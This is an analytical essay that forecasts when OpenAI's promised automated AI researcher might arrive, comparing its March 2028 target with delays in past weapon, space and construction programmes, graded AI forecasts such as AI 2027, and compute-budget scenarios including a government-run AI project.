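OpenAI has set a deadline of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a system that could carry out research projects largely by itself. It announced the target on 28 October 2025, about 29 months ahead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Most large programmes in the historical record would have missed a date set that early. The median delay of American weapon programmes approved between the 1970s and the 2000s was 25 to 32 percent of the planned time. A delay of that size would move OpenAI's date to the last months of 2028, but this estimate holds only if AI developers miss dates for the same reasons as weapon builders.

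### What frontier AI shares with past programmes

Early estimates have been least reliable for immature technologies, and an automated researcher is an immature technology. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on how its staff use coding agents, says that agents succeeded without human help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

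Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was confident about the earlier stage of the plan, an AI "research intern" due in September 2026. "I think we have the pieces," he said that spring in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk. He added that OpenAI mostly had to put them together. The Navy listed that kind of integration as one of the main risks for the Zumwalt destroyer.

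AI developers also compete for money, which gives them a reason to announce early dates. OpenAI presented its research targets on the same livestream as its new corporate structure and about $1.4 trillion of commitments for computing. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Altman said that if the research succeeded, the company would need much more infrastructure. An optimistic date helped the case for that spending. But Altman also said that OpenAI might be totally wrong and had missed goals "miserably" before. A promoter trying to mislead investors would have little reason to say this, although a spoken warning does little to weaken the pitch when most news reports lead with the date.

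The competition has taken place while budgets were growing. McNicol found much less cost growth in weapons approved during funding booms than during busts. If that pattern applies to AI at all, it suggests that targets set in 2025 were less distorted than they would have been in a downturn. His data cover cost and provide little evidence about dates.

Some past AI announcements have also been too optimistic. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and never released it, and Crusoe's last six buildings at Abilene are taking about a third longer than planned. These examples don't show how often AI developers are late.

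### Where the comparison is weaker

Auditors can check a finished weapon against its written specification, but nobody outside OpenAI has an agreed test for an automated researcher. Altman said he would rather set and define that goal than look for a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would satisfy everyone. Without an agreed test, cost and schedule ratios are hard to calculate, so the lesson about delay from past programmes is harder to apply. The lesson about scope cuts becomes more important, because a sponsor that can redefine the product can meet any date.

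Growing budgets are a better reason to expect different results. Freedom and the F-22 lost scope because their sponsors refused to add money. Frontier AI companies have instead raised their spending plans, so they can often pay for a second attempt. But even a company with a rising budget has to refuse some projects. Pachocki said that OpenAI reserves a large share of its compute for the methods it considers most scalable, even where smaller projects could use some of it more efficiently, because it would otherwise spread itself too thin.

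Copying software costs almost nothing, so an AI developer cannot suffer the rise in unit cost that followed the Navy's decision to buy three Zumwalts. But each running copy uses compute. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, up from $1,500 in September, and that of the heaviest tenth of users at about $23,000 or more. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own cost is probably lower. At those prices, a fixed budget of $1 million a day would support about 417 researchers at the median rate or 43 at the higher one. If researchers need more agents than planned, the company can run out of capacity, just as the Air Force ran out of money for F-22s.

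Stretching out a programme usually raises its cost, but falling prices reverse this effect. If the price of running a model at a given level of performance kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would fall by a factor of about 9 to 22 in 16 months. A sponsor that can wait may therefore save money, unless salaries and idle chips use up the saving. Developers in a race usually cannot wait, so this helps customers and governments more than it helps OpenAI.

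AI forecasters also get faster feedback than people who estimate the cost of tunnels, because they can check their predictions against new models several times a year. This should improve their estimates, but only if they keep the original predictions and grade them honestly.

### A reference-class forecast for the automated researcher

Reference-class forecasting deals with such arguments by looking first at how past projects turned out. In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) found that, for cost estimates made at the earliest planning stage, an allowance of 13 percent would have been enough for half the projects and 44 percent for four in five. To check this, they left out each of 18 projects in turn and predicted its allowance from the other 17. The smaller allowance was enough for 9 of the 18 and the larger one for 14,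 close to the intended shares.

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok also warn against adjusting the forecast because a project seems special. They recommend doing so only on strong evidence, since such adjustments can bring back the original optimism. Changing an AI forecast to account for rising budgets and falling prices would be an adjustment of this kind. But Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok excluded projects begun before 1993, when Hong Kong introduced a new way of setting reserves, so the method allows a forecaster to drop cases from a different regime.

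There is no reference class of finished automated researchers, so a forecaster has to use a different one. The table applies several delays to the 29 months between OpenAI's announcement and its deadline. Two rows use *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group later estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, or 75 percent when it averaged individual predictions. At 65 percent of the planned pace, 29 months of work takes 44.6 months (29 ÷ 0.65).

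| Reference class | Time taken compared with plan | Date implied for OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern, by OpenAI's own measure | On time | March 2028 |
| American weapons of the 1960s (mean) | 15% longer | July 2028 |
| American weapons approved from the 1970s to the 2000s (medians) | 25–32% longer | October to December 2028 |
| Last six buildings at Abilene | 33% longer | January 2029 |
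| *AI 2027*, at 75% of its pace | 33% longer | January 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, at 65% of its pace | 54% longer | July 2029 |

The dates span 16 months, more than half the length of the original plan, and the whole difference comes from the choice of reference class. None of the classes fits well. Weapon programmes have specifications and yearly budgets, Abilene is a construction site, and *AI 2027* was a forecast by outsiders, not a developer's plan. The research intern comes from the same company and the same announcement, but it is a single case, and OpenAI judged the result itself.

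The table also gives only a typical date for each class. Anyone who needs the system by a certain day, or needs safeguards ready before it arrives, needs the full range of likely dates. In Hong Kong, the allowance that left a one in five risk of overrun was more than three times the allowance that left an even chance. For AI, early arrival matters as well as delay, because a government that plans for 2029 would be unprepared for a system that arrives in 2027. A forecast should also include some chance that the system never arrives in the promised form, since the Pentagon and its overseers cancelled about a fifth of weapon programmes.

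### Which class fits a data centre

The choice of reference class changes the budget for a data centre. In the data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, solar projects cost 1.01 times their estimates on average and IT projects 1.73 times. Epoch AI estimated that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt used by its computers. A sponsor who applied the solar ratio would budget $44.4 billion per gigawatt, while one who applied the IT ratio would budget $76 billion, including a $32 billion reserve.

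There is a case for using either class. A data centre repeats the same racks and halls many times, as a solar farm repeats panels, and people usually call it an IT project. That label can be misleading, because an IT project often consists of writing or adapting software for one organisation, whereas most of the cost of a data centre is for mass-produced chips.

Estimating the hardware separately gives a more useful answer. About $30 billion of the $44 billion is for computing hardware, and a contract could fix its price before construction. If the hardware cost what the sponsor expected and the other $14 billion grew to 1.58 times its estimate, the average for building projects, the total would be about $52 billion, or 1.18 times the estimate. This assumes that the sponsor doesn't change its chip order, which is doubtful when a newer chip comes out every year or so. Switching to newer chips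 would also buy more compute, so not all of the extra spending would be cost growth.

### The research intern

OpenAI's claim to have met its September 2026 target for a research intern is the best available test of how reliable its dates are. Whether the claim holds depends on what the company had promised. The table collects wording from the October 2025 livestream, the March 2026 article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), and OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the November one.

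| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Can "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of compute | "Fully automated", can deliver larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous", takes on a few specific problems by itself, handles tasks that take a person a few days | Many agents working on problems too large or complex for people |
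| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment |

The definition of the intern was looser in September than in March, since "by itself" had become "under human direction". It was no looser than the first version, from October 2025, which required only a meaningful acceleration of human researchers. The evidence for loosening since March also rests partly on Heaven's description. In Heaven's article, Pachocki himself spoke of a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days, and OpenAI kept that task length in September.

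OpenAI's own measurements leave room for doubt. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, agents completed 35 percent of tasks of that length without help, up from 13 percent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent. OpenAI gave no success rate for the multi-day tasks named in the definition.

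These rates are estimates. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether a task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures would understate the improvement if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents did badly.

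Human interns need direction too, so an AI that succeeds at a third of day-long tasks might still count as a research intern. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told a reporter for The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. A fair test would compare human interns and AI agents on the same tasks, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

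By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running the agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the main ideas behind its recent GPT-6 Astra models still came mostly from people, although one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

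If the agents were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster. On OpenAI's internal version of an Epoch AI capability index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. But the two figures cover different periods and may not measure exactly the same thing. OpenAI also says its available compute has grown significantly, which would explain some acceleration without the agents.

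The forecast for 2028 depends partly on whether OpenAI met its first target, the intern, on time. A forecaster who accepts that it did would apply the historical delay only to the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028. A 15 percent delay then gives June 2028, and progress at 65 percent of the planned pace gives January 2029, half a year earlier than the date in the last row of the first table. A forecaster who thinks OpenAI weakened the target has no reason to limit the delay to those 18 months.

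The 2028 target has also become less demanding. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the original version as fully autonomous and able to run independent projects, but in September OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher under human supervision. This could be the start of a scope cut, or possibly a safety decision. OpenAI says it does not know how to safely reach AI systems that fully automate their own improvement, and in March Pachocki already wanted people in charge and setting the goals. An auditor in 2028 would have to decide whether a researcher that needs supervision still counts as "fully automated", and OpenAI could reasonably cite either version of the target.

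OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Weapon programmes are rarely delayed by a chief scientist who wants the whole industry to slow down, so the historical delays don't account for this possibility.

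### How AI forecasts have turned out

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is useful because the group made many dated, numerical predictions and later graded them. The scenario describes AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any person's, during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity advanced relative to the forecast, with 0.5 meaning half the predicted pace. Its summary figures ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 when it combined categories, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group prefers the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which it doesn't consider that important. The preference is reasonable, but it moves the date implied for OpenAI's target from about September 2028 (at 0.84) to July 2029 (at 0.65).

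The scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

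Two of the grades for *AI 2027* depend on the baseline, as cost growth does in weapons programmes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task AI can complete. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path in the group's published graph, which contained an error. *AI 2027* is therefore accurate when graded against the corrected path but too optimistic when graded against the published one.

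The other grade concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. A METR trial, published after the scenario, found that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, which made its old forecast look much worse. In a reply to a reader, a member of the group said that the speed-up had grown considerably during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh. A similar reply on the blog Second Thoughts attributes the low score mostly to the new starting estimate, not to slower change. Weapon estimators face the same problem, because an error in the first estimate later looks like poor progress.

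The scenario's predictions for 2026 were harder to meet. One was that the leading AI company would be valued at $2.5 trillion, and OpenAI is now seeking money at half that valuation. The group lengthened its timelines during 2025. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and the group thinks even this is too early.

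Other forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In an AI Digest survey from the start of 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

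The median expert forecast for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In February 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033 and 25 percent by 2029. AGI forecasts have thus moved earlier, while cost estimates usually have to be revised upward. The shift does not prove that the earlier experts were wrong, since AGI has not arrived by most definitions and surveys define it differently.

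Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded ten forecasts it had made in 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The forecasters graded themselves and had much room to decide what counted as "partial". Still, the evidence from 2025 gives little support for discounting every AI forecast by a fixed amount. Benchmark results fell below some predictions and above others, while revenue beat several. A correction based on weapon programmes is easier to defend for a date that a company announces for its own product, since the company has something to gain from optimism.

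### What happens if budgets stop growing

Steadily rising compute has helped AI developers recover from failed training runs and bad estimates. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Epoch AI disputes his related view that running costs will stay high. The AI Futures Project also expects training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. With that included, its adjusted scenario starts in mid-2028, about six months later than before, and ends in mid-2030, about a year later.

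A single cut in compute causes a fixed delay, but slower growth causes a delay that accumulates. A developer that loses a third of its compute once and then continues to grow at 5 times a year, the recent rate for frontier language models, recovers the loss in about three months (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.25 years). The next table shows how long a developer takes to reach a target that needs 100 times more effective compute. The last column assumes that better methods triple each year what a unit of compute can achieve.

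| Growth in compute | Years to target, same methods | Years to target, improving methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 times a year | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| None | Never | 4.2 |

Better methods make a fixed budget much less restrictive than it was for Space Station Freedom, where no new technique could replace missing launches. The last column is probably too optimistic for the lower rows, because researchers need compute to develop better methods. If their experiments slowed in proportion to the compute available, the developer would lose some of the gains from better methods when it most needed them.

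AI agents could make this shortage worse. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what share of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and separately what share of its staff. The median answers were 30 percent of compute and 40 percent of staff. This suggests that staff value the agents, but a hypothetical trade is weaker evidence than an actual one. If total compute were fixed, managers would have to divide it between agents, experiments and training, and an overrun in one would leave less for the others.

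OpenAI has moved compute between projects quickly. When it tightened security for its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips used for experiments with that class of model fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Chip use for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. By these figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the compute, and total use fell by only about 2 percent. A shipyard that stops building one class of destroyer cannot switch to another in a week, but an AI developer can stop a project without wasting the budget. A spending cap would therefore probably eliminate whole projects before it left the main one half finished.

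The effect of a limit also depends on its source. A shortage of electricity delays every developer that depends on new data centres, so their relative positions may not change. Investors can withdraw from one company while its rivals keep their funding, and a company that depends on outside financing has a reason to promise early results when it has the least money to deliver them. McNicol found the most unrealistic baselines under those conditions.

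### A national AI project

Past programmes would be most comparable to an AI project that a government ran and funded through yearly appropriations. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a programme could train with ample funding and political support.

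At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, about $122 billion a year at today's scale. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo level, with 80 percent going to chips that get 30 percent better value each year. Chips that offer 4.4 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their peak speed, would give

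0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 4.4 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

This is more than 5,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. A separate estimate based on Nvidia's sales was about 3 × 10^29, and the article's final estimate was 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027. That much compute would need about 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. Both estimates assume that the project could buy or take over most of the suitable chips in the country without pushing up their price.

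Part of the argument about money is now out of date. The four largest cloud companies planned capital spending for 2026 of about three times the Apollo figure, although much of it serves ordinary customers. A government could therefore spend as much as it did on Apollo and still have a smaller budget than private industry. Its main advantage would be the ability to concentrate resources in one project. Berg and Ho calculate that combining the compute of American companies would make the largest project four or five times bigger, which equals about a year of progress at recent growth rates.

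Yearly appropriations could take away some of that advantage. NASA received 64 percent of what it requested for Space Station Freedom, and the cut led it to drop much of the station's design. If Congress gave the AI project the same share of the Apollo-level budget each year, the calculation above would give 7.6 × 10^28 operations. The compute of frontier models has grown so fast that this would set the project back by only about three months of growth. Under the formula for training error used earlier, with an exponent of 0.15, the part of the error that more compute can remove would be 7 percent higher, so on this simple calculation the cut would do modest damage to a training run.

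Delays would hurt the project more. Berg and Ho note that developers have to run experiments and smaller trial runs before each large increase in scale, which take time whatever the budget. If Congress approved the money late, the project could not make up for lost months by running more experiments at once. Unlike steel or labour for a warship, chips bought a year later would be about 30 percent better value, but private rivals would have bought the same chips without waiting for Congress.

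A government project would also have many of the features that make past programmes informative. Officials would need a named product to justify the money, as DARPA's director did in 1983, and they would set a baseline that auditors could check. Contractors would compete for shares of a limited budget. A new administration could withdraw the funding, as a British government did for a time with the Edinburgh supercomputer. Forecasters would have good grounds for using the delays and cuts in weapon and space programmes to predict those of the project. They would also have far better records of its original promises than any private AI developer now publishes.
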